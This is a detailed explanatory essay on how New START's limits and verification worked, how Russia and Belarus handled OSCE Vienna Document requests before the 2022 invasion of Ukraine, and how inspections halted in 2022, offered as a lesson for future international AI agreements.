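# The suspension of strategic arms control during Russia's war on Ukraine, and what it predicts for AI agreements

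## What New START limited and how each side checked the other

In strategic arms control agreements, the United States and Russia, and the Soviet Union before it, have capped their long-range nuclear weapons and given each other ways to check that the caps hold. These weapons, which can reach one country from the other, are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos or on trucks, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Other agreements developed alongside these, covering nuclear tests, tanks and aircraft in Europe, and notice of military exercises. Between 2022 and 2026, during Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, many of the checks stopped, one after another. The caps on long-range weapons lasted longer, at least by both governments' account. People who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence often borrow from arms control, so the order in which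 these arrangements failed is evidence about what an AI agreement might lose first if its members were on opposite sides of a war.

By 2022 New START was the only treaty still limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it ran from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. It replaced the START treaty of 1991, which had expired in December 2009, and the much less detailed Moscow Treaty of 2002, which capped warheads without defining how to count them.

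### The ceilings and the counting rules

New START set three ceilings, its central limits, and gave each side until 5 February 2018 to get under them:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not (a launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires a missile)

Under those ceilings each side could choose its own mix of forces. A missile counted as deployed when it sat in an operational launcher. If a crew removed it for maintenance, both missile and launcher became non-deployed, and the missile's warheads no longer counted. The ceiling of 800 guarded against abuse of this rule. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, provided to the Senate, explains that this ceiling restricted the empty launchers and idle bombers that a side could keep in reserve and then load quickly,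 which arms controllers call breakout. The treaty put no ceiling on missiles outside launchers, warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons.

New START changed the rule for counting warheads. Under the 1991 treaty, the two sides calculated warhead totals by multiplying the number of launchers by an agreed number for each type of missile, usually the most it had been tested with (US Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, so a missile built for ten but loaded with four counts as four. The unit counted is the re-entry vehicle, the cone-shaped shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and a shell with a conventional warhead counts the same as one with a nuclear warhead.

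The new counting rule gave both militaries more freedom and produced a more accurate total, but it made that total harder to check. Under the old rule, anyone who could count silos by satellite could work out the number of warheads. Because two identical silos may hold different numbers of warheads under the new rule, the other side has to inspect them or trust the owner's count.

The rule for bombers is cruder. Each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, although it may be able to carry 16 to 20. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually aboard would have given zero, and the negotiators settled on one. The US government also defended the low count by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and therefore make a crisis more stable. Under these rules, a force of ten submarine missiles with four warheads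 each, twenty silo missiles with one each and five bombers counts as 65 warheads on 35 deployed missiles and bombers, regardless of how many bombs are stored at the bomber base.

Both sides met the February 2018 deadline. Russia had declared 1,796 deployed warheads in September 2016, which was lawful because the limits had not yet taken effect, but it had reduced the number to 1,444 by the deadline. In the last declarations before the invasion, dated 1 September 2021, Russia reported 1,458 warheads on 527 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States reported 1,389 on 665. Counting both deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, the United States had 800, exactly the limit, and Russia had 742.

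### What each check could show

Each side declared its own warhead total, and the treaty provided several ways to check it, though neither side ever counted all of the other's warheads. Arms controllers call this whole system verification.

The first check, and the one that needed the least help from the other side, was each state's own satellites and other remote sensors, known in arms control as national technical means. Article X of New START obliged each side not to destroy, blind or jam the other's, and not to hide its forces from them, though weather shelters and ordinary covers at missile bases stayed lawful. Satellites can look anywhere, including at places the host never declared. They can find silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of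 the New START Treaty* covering 2024 said that the treaty's cooperative measures provided information on Russian forces that satellites and sensors could not supply alone.

The baseline for verification was a data exchange in which each side sent the other updated numbers, types and locations of its weapons every six months. Each side reported its warheads as a grand total, as separate totals for land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and by base. Either government could publish the totals that counted against the ceilings, but coordinates, serial numbers and site diagrams stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them.

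These totals fluctuated from one declaration to the next. Russia declared 1,326 deployed warheads in March 2020 and 1,447 six months later. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, attributed the rise to launchers passing through maintenance and upgrades. The total can therefore change by 121 warheads without any change of policy, and a government that no longer receives the data has to guess where in that range the other side's total falls.

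In the months in between, the two sides sent each other notifications, each reporting a single change. Most went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently linked offices in Washington and Moscow. A side had five days to report that a missile had gone from deployed to non-deployed. It also had to report changes such as conversions, eliminations, movements between declared sites and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, any heavy bomber that left its home country for more than 24 hours.

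The change-of-status messages were the most informative about the warhead count. If a Russian submarine went into long-term maintenance and its crew unloaded the missiles, Washington learned from the notification that a known group of warheads had left the total. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, so the other knew when to point a satellite camera at the gate. The 1991 treaty had let American inspectors live outside the Russian plant at Votkinsk to watch the missiles come out. New START dropped that arrangement, and its critics in Washington complained.

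Unique identifiers let each side tell one missile from another. Every missile and heavy bomber under the treaty carried its own number, usually its factory serial number, and the shared database listed where each one was. The 1991 treaty had required unique identifiers only for mobile ICBMs. Satellite photographs of the same type of missile at two bases a week apart cannot show whether there are one or two missiles, but an inspector can tell by reading the numbers. A missile at a site where the database did not list it was a violation whether or not the total exceeded the ceiling. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts the identifiers among the provisions that significantly improved American knowledge of the Russian arsenal.

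On-site inspections were the only check that let inspectors see the weapons in person. Each side could carry out eighteen a year at short notice. Ten were Type One inspections, at operating bases, and eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. In exceptional cases a host could temporarily exempt a facility from inspection, a provision that became important in August 2022.

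In a Type One inspection at a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile there. The inspectors chose one missile to examine only after hearing these figures. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them and compare the count with the declared number. If the hosts said that an object on the front of the missile was not nuclear, such as a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could check with radiation detectors. They could also read identifiers and count the non-deployed weapons on the base. At an air base, they inspected up to three bombers.

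The inspection is effective because the hosts must commit to a number for every missile before they know which one the visitors will choose. Any false figure on the list could therefore be caught.

The risk of getting caught depended on the scale of the cheating. Suppose a state put extra warheads on one in ten of its deployed missiles and filed false numbers for them, and inspectors chose missiles at random. A single count would have a one in ten chance of exposing the cheating, and ten counts in a year would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the state overloaded only two missiles out of three hundred, the same ten counts would catch it less than 7 percent of the time. Inspectors could beat these odds with a hint from intelligence, but the odds would be worse if some of the ten visits went to places other than missile bases. The inspections were therefore a serious obstacle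 to cheating on a militarily useful scale, but not to a small excess. The Congressional Research Service explains the random choice of missile as a way to deter a side from deploying extra warheads. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* puts more weight on the information gained from first-hand counts on up to ten missiles a year, and adds that the risk of detection can also deter false declarations.

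Type Two inspections confirmed that spare missiles were where the database listed them, that each side had destroyed what it reported destroyed, and that closed bases had stayed closed. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, so these inspections were the main assurance that neither side was secretly adding them to its deployed force.

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year for each side, but in practice they exchanged data on one. None of the treaty's ceilings depended on this data, but it gave each side some insight into the performance of the other's missiles, which counting silos or warheads could not provide.

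The United States and Russia took disputes about the treaty to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The commission decided how many test flights they would share data on, and it could adjust technical rules without a formal amendment. Either side could also use it to ask whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty, or why a count had changed.

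The treaty gave neither side a way to force the other to resolve a complaint. The United States had stopped counting some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers after converting them so that they could no longer fire or carry nuclear weapons. Russia objected that it could not confirm that the conversions were permanent. The treaty entitled Russia to a demonstration of the conversions but not to reject them, and the complaint was still unresolved when the two countries extended the treaty in 2021.

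### How much the two sides used the checks

By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections, sent 25,449 notifications, made 42 data exchanges and held 19 meetings of the commission. These State Department figures appear in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law.

Almost all of the 328 inspections carried out in New START's first twelve years took place in the first nine. Each side used all eighteen of its permitted inspections in each of those nine years, for a combined 324, and each carried out two more in early 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* already gave the total as 328 in 2020, alongside 19,852 notifications. Over the next three years, the two governments exchanged more than 5,500 further notifications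 but carried out no inspections.

Those nine full years include 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine began. Inspections continued even as relations between Moscow and Washington fell to their worst point since the Cold War. Any account of what happened after 2022 has to allow for the fact that a violent crisis over Ukraine did not by itself end the inspections. In 2014, however, the United States was not arming Ukraine on anything like the later scale, and US airspace was still open to Russian aircraft.

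### Withdrawal, expiry and suspension

News reports about New START have often confused the different ways a treaty can stop working. Either side could legally withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had put its supreme interests at risk, and the treaty would end three months after it gave notice. Expiry requires no decision. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by no more than five years, so it could not last beyond 5 February 2026.

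A state that suspends a treaty claims to stop carrying it out for a time while remaining a party to it. New START has no procedure for suspension, and when Russia announced one in 2023, the United States called it legally invalid. Withdrawal or expiry ends both the treaty's limits and its checks, but a state that suspends can refuse the checks while saying it still respects the limits, as Russia did.

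A pause by mutual consent is milder than any of these, since neither side breaks a rule.

### Arms control on the eve of the invasion

By then, New START was the only one left of a larger group of treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned US and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, two months before the invasion.

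New START came within two days of expiring in 2021. Donald Trump's administration had wanted a replacement that would include China and cover every kind of nuclear warhead, and then, late in 2020, tried and failed to agree a short extension with Moscow. Joe Biden's administration announced on 21 January 2021, its second day, that it would seek the full five-year extension. The governments exchanged notes on 26 January, and Vladimir Putin signed the ratifying law on 29 January (Russian Embassy in the USA, *President of Russia Vladimir Putin signed the Federal Law*, 2021). A second exchange of notes on 3 February completed the extension. Biden did not need a new Senate vote because the treaty's text provided for the extension.

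Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, welcomed the extension, citing the insight the United States gained from data exchanges and on-site inspections. By then there had been no inspections for ten months, because the two governments had agreed in March 2020 to halt them due to COVID-19, at first only until 1 May. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* dates the gap from 1 April 2020 and judges that notifications and satellites provided adequate verification in the meantime. The State Department seemed to agree, since it certified Russia as compliant on the information available at the end of 2020.

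That judgment was reasonable for a short gap in inspections. Satellites and notifications could still track launchers, and Russia's declared warhead total was well below the ceiling. But satellites and notifications could not show whether a given missile carried the number of warheads its owner claimed, and the evidence on that kept getting older. By early 2022 the gap was longer than the sixteen months between the end of the 1991 treaty and the first New START inspection in April 2011.

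When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Russia were still exchanging data and notifications on schedule, but neither had inspected the other's nuclear bases for almost two years. They had agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19. To resume them, each government would now have to agree, during a war, to let the other's inspectors back onto its bases.

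## Ukraine's use of the Vienna Document before the invasion

On 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, Ukraine used its right under the Vienna Document to formally ask Russia to explain the troops gathering along Ukraine's border. The Vienna Document is an agreement of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states across Europe, Central Asia and North America include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Under it, states report on their armed forces to one another, announce their larger exercises and admit each other's inspectors. These measures are meant to make preparations for an attack harder to hide and to reduce the risk of mistaking ordinary training for them. The agreement does not limit weapons, unlike the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe and which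 Russia left in 2023.

### What the document requires

Governments agreed on the first Vienna Document in 1990 and have revised it several times. The 2011 edition took effect on 1 December that year, after eleven years of deadlock over revisions, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*.

Under the Vienna Document, each state sends the others a yearly report on how its forces are organised, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they hold. Almost all the document's rules apply only in a zone that covers Europe and Central Asia but not the Asian part of Russia.

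States must also announce exercises above a certain size, normally at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers to bigger ones. They must give written notice of the largest exercises long in advance, in an annual declaration due by 15 November. In April 2021, Russia's delegation listed the thresholds and accused Ukraine of ignoring them, in a statement that the OSCE (2021) attached to its journal. Reaching any one figure in a row of the table triggers the duty.

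| Duty | Troops | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the exercise | 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Invite observers | 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 |
| Include it in the November declaration | 40,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 900 |

The figures apply to a single exercise under a single operational command. A government can therefore divide a large deployment into several exercises, each with its own command and fewer than 9,000 troops, and not have to announce any of them.

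States can check what they are told by inspecting an area where they suspect an exercise and by visiting individual units to compare them with the annual data, but the quotas are small. No state has to accept more than three area inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, so the other 56 states compete for three inspections of European Russia. A state must also accept one unit visit a year for every sixty units it declares, up to fifteen.

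All these commitments are politically but not legally binding. Governments adopted the document by consensus in an OSCE forum, and no parliament ratified it. A state that ignores it can expect criticism, but its neighbours gain no legal claim against it. Every change needs the consent of all 57 states, including Russia, although the document should be easier to update without ratification.

### How a state demands an explanation

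Chapter III of the Vienna Document, on risk reduction, applies when one state's troops alarm another. Its paragraph 16 covers military activity that is unusual, unscheduled, away from the troops' normal peacetime locations and militarily significant. These criteria set no numerical threshold, so a state can ask about a deployment too small to require an announcement.

The worried state sends its request over the OSCE's communications network, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the worried state can call for a meeting with the other state. The country chairing the OSCE convenes the meeting within another 48 hours, and other concerned states may attend.

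The last step is a joint meeting of the OSCE's two decision-making bodies, the Permanent Council, where ambassadors handle political business, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military matters. The chair again has at most 48 hours to arrange it, as Ukraine's ambassador explained in Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates new OSCE meeting over Russian troops at border*. The two bodies assess the situation and can recommend ways to calm it, but a joint decision needs the agreement of every state, including the one being questioned. Under paragraph 18, that state may also invite the others to visit the area, but it doesn't have to.

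### The spring of 2021

Ukraine had used paragraph 16 before. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine demands Russia's explanation of army drills near border* describes a request over Russian drills, apparently in April 2014, with the same 48-hour deadline.

In March and April 2021 Russia massed forces near Ukraine and in annexed Crimea. Ukraine sent its request on 7 April. According to Ukrinform's *OSCE condemns Russia's military activities on border with Ukraine and requires explanation*, Russia replied that it saw no reason to apply the procedure, and Germany and France found this answer too brief and general. Thirty-nine states took part in the consultations on 10 April, but Russia did not attend. These dates and the attendance figure come from the British ambassador's speech at the joint meeting on 14 April, which the UK government published as *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*.

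The U.S. Mission to the OSCE (2021) regretted that Russia had so far refused to participate in that joint meeting, held on 14 April. But the British ambassador noted that a Russian delegate was present, and the OSCE journal contains a long Russian statement.

The Russian delegation described the troop movements as routine, planned training at the end of the winter season, which took place on Russia's own territory and did not have to be announced. It pointed out that the Defence Ministry was covering the exercises on its website, and added that Russia's replies had been as detailed as Ukraine's requests deserved. It also accused Ukraine of conducting military activity with up to 70,000 personnel since 2014 in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces, without announcing it or inviting observers. Russia opposed any decision or recommendation by the meeting,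 so other states could only read out their own recommendations.

When Ukraine raised those recommendations in the Permanent Council on 29 April, Russia objected that the mechanism's possibilities "have been exhausted" (OSCE journal, *1311th Plenary Meeting of the Council*, 2021).

Russia's claim that it had nothing to announce was hard to reconcile with its own military's figures. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying the recent activity involved 300,000 personnel, 35,000 weapons and pieces of equipment, and about 900 aircraft. The personnel figure is more than thirty times the troop threshold. The total may well have covered many separate exercises, each below the threshold on paper. If so, Russia benefited considerably from the rule about a single operational command.

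Russia's defence minister announced in late April that some of the troops would withdraw. A month later, the U.S. Mission to the OSCE reported in *Russia's Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (2021) that significant numbers were still in place. But Russia did not launch its full-scale invasion that spring, which matters for judging how useful its refusal to explain itself was as a warning.

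### Ukraine's request of February 2022

On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to state the purpose, exact location and end date of its activities, and the units and equipment involved, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE* reported. The reply was due on 13 February. Late that day Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, said Russia had failed to respond and asked for a meeting within 48 hours.

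Russia had replied, but its reply had almost no substance. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, Moscow answered that it was conducting no "unusual" activity near Ukraine's borders and that there were no grounds for starting the procedure. The ministry added that it could have ignored the request because of its wording on Crimea. Canada, which supported Ukraine, also mentioned a Russian response and complained that it made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns. On 14 February, Russia sent a formal message refusing to attend either the consultations or a joint meeting.

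The consultations went ahead on 15 February with 44 states but without Russia. (Ukraine's delegation later gave the date as 16 February, but the European Union, Canada and the OSCE's list of that week's meetings all give 15 February.) Ukraine then asked for the joint meeting.

Russian diplomats still attended the Permanent Council's weekly session on 17 February, where they ridiculed Western warnings of an "imminent invasion" and listed the predicted dates that had passed without one, from April 2021 to 16 February. They added, "Now, apparently, there will be new dates," according to the journal of the OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022). The British delegation urged them to attend the joint meeting the next morning, but they did not.

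At that meeting, Ukraine estimated the Russian forces near its border and in Crimea at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, with more than 1,800 tanks and over 4,800 armoured combat vehicles. Even the lower troop figure was fourteen times the threshold for announcing an exercise. Russia had been saying for several days that some units had finished training and were going home. The EU asked which units these were and when they would be back at their bases, and called on Russia to host a visit to the areas concerned. Ukraine recalled that after similar assurances in April 2021, military hardware had stayed near its border. The session closed after two hours and ten minutes with the next meeting "to be announced", according to the journal of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), and Russia invaded six days later.

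In both years, Russia argued that it was doing nothing the Vienna Document required it to report. This was largely irrelevant, because the thresholds determine when a state must announce an exercise on its own initiative, not when a neighbour may ask about one. Paragraph 16 also does not exempt troops on home soil, where most build-ups happen. Italy's delegation had said in 2021 that nobody was assessing Russia's right to hold manoeuvres on its own territory, and that the issue was their purpose and the threat other states perceived in them. Russia's assertion that the activity was not "unusual" did address the right test, but Russia gave no figures that anyone could check.

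### The Baltic states' request to Belarus

Belarus faced the same procedure that week and responded differently. On 9 February Lithuania, also acting for Latvia and Estonia, asked it about Union Resolve 2022, a large joint exercise with Russia on Belarusian territory. Belarus replied on 11 February. It took part in the consultations on 14 February and in the joint meeting on 16 February, where it said that the exercise was below the Vienna Document's thresholds and threatened nobody, and that the Baltic states were politicising the matter. It did not say how many troops were involved or when the Russians would leave.

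Other delegations disputed the threshold claim in statements attached to the journal of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022). Lithuania cited the Belarusian general in charge of combat training, who had said publicly in January that almost all of Belarus's armed forces would take part, together with Russian units. The United States put the Russian contingent alone at roughly 30,000. It also complained that Belarus had refused a Latvian inspection because of COVID-19 while hosting a massive exercise.

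Belarus did invite Lithuania and Latvia to send observers to the last phase of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February. Lithuania welcomed the offer but insisted that voluntary gestures could not replace the agreed measures. Choosing which countries to invite and when also gave Belarus a good deal of control over what observers could see.

Ukraine dealt with Belarus mostly through direct talks between the two defence ministries and their military attachés. The OSCE journals record no formal Ukrainian request to Belarus under Chapter III. Ukraine's delegation called the talks a positive sign but not a substitute for the multilateral procedure.

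Belarus gave an incomplete reply, but it admitted that some of the units from Russia's Eastern Military District, thousands of kilometres away, were in Belarus for tasks outside the exercise. It described those tasks as border defence. Ukraine counted fifteen Russian battalion groups in Belarus, most of them near Ukraine's northern border. On 24 February Russian troops crossed that border and headed for Kyiv.

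### Whether the mechanism failed

In April 2021, the Czech delegation said that a consultation mechanism cannot function if one of the states refuses to consult. The events of 2022 support this. Both ways of establishing the facts, a full answer or a visit, required Russia's consent, and the Vienna Document set no penalty for refusing.

The Czechs wanted to modernise the document and pointed to a proposal, backed by 34 states, that included a special inspection for such situations. This might have helped slightly, since turning away inspectors is more conspicuous than sending an empty reply. But Belarus turned away Latvia's inspectors under the existing rules without much difficulty. Making the document legally binding would not have solved this either, because a treaty cannot physically force a state to admit inspectors.

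A more favourable view is that the mechanism gave warning. If Russia had been training, it would have had little reason to withhold the units' names and return date, so its refusal to give them was evidence that it was not training. Canada's delegation reasoned this way on 18 February, when it asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true.

The events of spring 2021 weaken this argument, because Russia gave much the same refusal then and did not invade. A government that relied on refusals alone would have wrongly expected an invasion that spring. Russia's diplomats exploited this weakness when they mocked predicted invasion dates that had passed. The participants also learned of the build-up from sources outside the procedure. Ukraine had its own estimates, and Canada cited public satellite images that showed more Russian units still arriving.

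The procedure's benefit was diplomatic rather than military. Within a week, Russia had to either explain itself or refuse to in front of 44 governments, and after that nobody could plausibly blame the crisis on a misunderstanding. But the same communications network, which was meant to calm fears, also carried a pretext for war. Lithuania complained that Russia was using it to accuse Ukraine of planning to retake Donbas by force.

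The contrast with Belarus suggests that a poor answer can be more useful to the other side than not attending. Belarus claimed a size for the exercise and admitted that some Russian units were not part of it, which gave its neighbours more to test than the very little Russia gave them.

### The document after the invasion

Russia did not formally leave the Vienna Document when it invaded, and it had no ratification to revoke. It appears to have stopped supplying its annual military data from 2023. It is less clear how many inspections and unit visits Russia still conducted or hosted. The arrangement had been lopsided even before the war. Canada complained in February 2022 that Russia routinely inspected other countries while obstructing inspections on its own territory.

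Russia later announced that it was suspending New START, but it could stop sending its Vienna Document data without any announcement. Its neighbours could only protest that it had broken its promise.

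## Closed airspace, visas and the halt to inspections, February to August 2022

The first part of arms control that the war stopped was the strategic stability dialogue, which no treaty required. Russian and American officials had been meeting since 2021 to discuss how to lower the risk of nuclear war and what might replace New START after 2026. The United States suspended the dialogue in February 2022, after the invasion.

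Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin launched the dialogue at their meeting in June 2021. At its third session, in Geneva in January 2022, Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, said Washington wanted to discuss shorter-range nuclear weapons as well as long-range ones. The United States was also willing to discuss missiles in Europe and the size of military exercises. Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, called for quick action on arms control talks. But Russia also wanted NATO to stop admitting new members, and the two sides' differences on that were irreconcilable, according to Wan's chapter *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In April a Russian official confirmed that the dialogue was "frozen" and speculated that it might resume after Russia completed its "special military operation".

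The suspension removed the most likely path to a successor treaty, but New START's own checks did not depend on it. On 1 March, a few days into the war, Russia and the United States exchanged data on their nuclear forces as the treaty required. Hans Kristensen called this "nothing short of amazing" in a blog post quoted in *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (Bugos, 2022). In April Russia gave the United States advance notice of a test of the Sarmat, its new heavy ICBM. The Pentagon delayed and then cancelled a test of its Minuteman III missile in March to avoid raising tensions.

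The United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of COVID-19. They began discussing how to restart them in mid-2021, more than a year later, but could not agree, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The war then made it harder for Russian inspectors to travel to the United States.

### How a Russian inspection team travelled

The two governments did much of the paperwork for inspections long before any flight. Each kept a list of up to 300 inspectors and could add names every 45 days. The host could object to an inspector only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal indictment on its territory or an earlier expulsion. It also had to issue visas, with a 30-day deadline for the first lists in 2011. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of 2010 sets out these rules.

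An inspection team could fly in its own government's aircraft if the host had accepted that type of plane. The host issued standing diplomatic clearance numbers for these flights, and the shared database listed the routes. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* limited each plane to ten crew and gave it the call sign START with a number, from the even hundreds for Russia and the odd hundreds for the United States.

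The inspecting side announced a visit at least 32 hours before its team arrived, but did not say which base the team would inspect. The host had to approve the flight plan at least three hours before the plane left its last airfield outside the host's airspace. Each country had two points of entry, where escorts met the team and examined its equipment. The team leader normally named the base within four hours of landing, and the host then had 24 hours to get the inspectors there.

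The rules allowed inspectors to travel in two other ways, on a scheduled commercial flight or on an aircraft flying to the host country for an Open Skies mission. But both countries had left the Open Skies Treaty before the war.

New START bound only the United States and Russia. The United States could promise a Russian inspection team visas and clearance through American airspace, but not permission to fly over or stop in Canada or Germany. By early March 2022, the United States and the European Union had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft (Meduza, *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty*). The table shows where wartime restrictions affected a Russian team's journey.

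| What the team needed | Who controlled it | Effect of the wartime restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| US visas | United States | Washington said in March 2023 that inspectors had them |
| Clearance through US airspace | United States | General closure to Russian aircraft, but Washington cancelled the standing clearances for treaty flights only in June 2023 |
| Passage through other airspace | Each country on the route | US allies and partners closed their airspace to Russian aircraft |
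| Transit visas | Each country where the team stopped | Stricter rules, according to Russia |
| Servicing of the aircraft at the US airport | US suppliers, at Russia's expense | Financial sanctions could have complicated payment |
| Hotels, meals and ground transport | United States | None, because the host paid |

The host country covered most of the costs of a visit once the plane had landed, so the sanctions on Russia's banks mattered less than they might have. The Russian Foreign Ministry did not mention a blocked payment when it listed its complaints in August, though it did refer to "other issues known to the U.S.", which might have included one.

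### The American notice and the Russian exemption

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the COVID-19 pause in inspections. The pause depended on both governments' consent, so either could end it, and Washington considered that it could again use its ordinary right to inspect at short notice. Russia argued that it was too early to restart inspections before the two sides had dealt with the new travel problems.

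In August the United States notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all of its inspectable facilities. According to the German broadcaster DW, Ryabkov said the notice had triggered this decision, because an inspection in the coming days looked like an "outright provocation" given the state of relations.

Sources differ by a day on when this happened. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, which relies on a State Department report, dates the American notice to 8 August and the exemption to the following day. But the Russian Foreign Ministry said it had informed Washington of the exemption on 8 August, and Russian news agencies carried its statement that day, so the exemption can hardly date from 9 August. Since both accounts put the American notice first, it must have reached Moscow by the 8th.

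Accounts also differ on what Russia was objecting to. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reported a complaint that the United States had tried to inspect "without prior notice". That cannot be literally right if, as Ryabkov said, a notice prompted the decision. The ministry objected to a restart "without prior arrangement", according to the English version of its statement quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, an article on a Russian defence site. It was complaining that Washington had gone ahead before the two sides had agreed on terms. The treaty did not require such an agreement, only the 32 hours' notice.

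The exemption also covered places where Russia might have to exhibit new or converted weapons. The statement in Interfax's *Russia making sites subject to inspections under New START temporarily unavailable* (2022) gives several reasons: US allies and partners had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian inspectors, transit countries had tightened their visa rules for the inspectors and crews, and American inspectors faced neither problem on their way to Russia. The ministry called the exemption temporary and promised to lift it "immediately" once the two sides had solved the problems, but set no date.

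The ministry also cited COVID-19, claiming that the United States was recording more than 120,000 new cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day. (In the English version published as TASS's *Russia notifies US it is exempting its facilities from inspections* (2022), the pandemic is receding, which would have been an odd reason to stop inspections and is probably a translation error.)

Igor Vishnevetsky, a senior arms control official at the ministry, did not expect a quick answer. He told TASS that the Americans would need to study everything and decide what they were willing to do next (JURIST, *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*, 2022). The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the State Department's first public response was that it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential. This confidentiality is one reason outsiders still find the dispute hard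 to judge.

### The clause Russia used

Russia relied on a rule that allows temporary exemptions from inspection, and did not yet claim to suspend New START. The rule is paragraph 5 of Section I of Part Five of the Protocol, the detailed rules attached to the treaty. It lets a host country exempt "appropriate facilities" "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The host must notify the other side through diplomatic channels and explain its reason.

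Russia followed that procedure. The paragraph also sets no maximum number of facilities and no time limit, so Moscow could argue that it had complied with the treaty's text.

The State Department published the US legal response in its yearly report to Congress in January 2023. It said the exemption was invalid because the clause was meant for "specific conditions at a specific facility or facilities", and Russia had named neither.

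The American reading is stronger. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* had described the clause in similar terms twelve years before the dispute. According to that document, the two sides had wanted to keep inspectors away from facilities involved in contingency operations "unrelated to the U.S.-Russian strategic relationship", and had agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. Its examples are an air base supporting a military operation and a facility badly damaged in a natural disaster. Russia could fairly reply that this was an American account of what both sides had meant, written to reassure American senators.

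But the wording of the clause also weakens Russia's case. "Appropriate facilities" suggests that only some facilities qualify, and it is hard to see why every missile base, submarine base and repair plant in Russia would. Russia's travel complaints concerned the journey to the United States and had no bearing on whether a Russian base could receive visitors. If such a complaint were enough, either country could stop all inspections whenever it liked by calling the case exceptional.

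Russia's blanket exemption was harder to defend than a narrower one would have been. Russia could have closed only an air base supporting the war, cited that military operation as the reason, and left the other bases open to inspectors. That would have come close to the first American example.

In August the State Department still said that Russia was upholding the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington did not find Russia noncompliant until the following January, in the same report that contained the legal argument.

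### Whether Russian inspectors could have reached the United States

Russia mainly argued that inspections would have favoured the United States, because Western restrictions were, in the ministry's words, "de facto depriving" Russia of its right to inspect there. In mid-August State Department spokesman Ned Price replied that the sanctions were "fully compatible" with New START and did not prevent Russian inspections. A Russian diplomat then made a more cautious claim than the ministry's, telling TASS that the restrictions "impede, if not block" Russia's ability to inspect.

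The U.S. State Department gave a more detailed answer seven months later in a fact sheet, *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023). It said that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas, that Russia's treaty aircraft had "viable air routes", that inspectors could also take commercial flights, and that no sanctions prevented the inspections.

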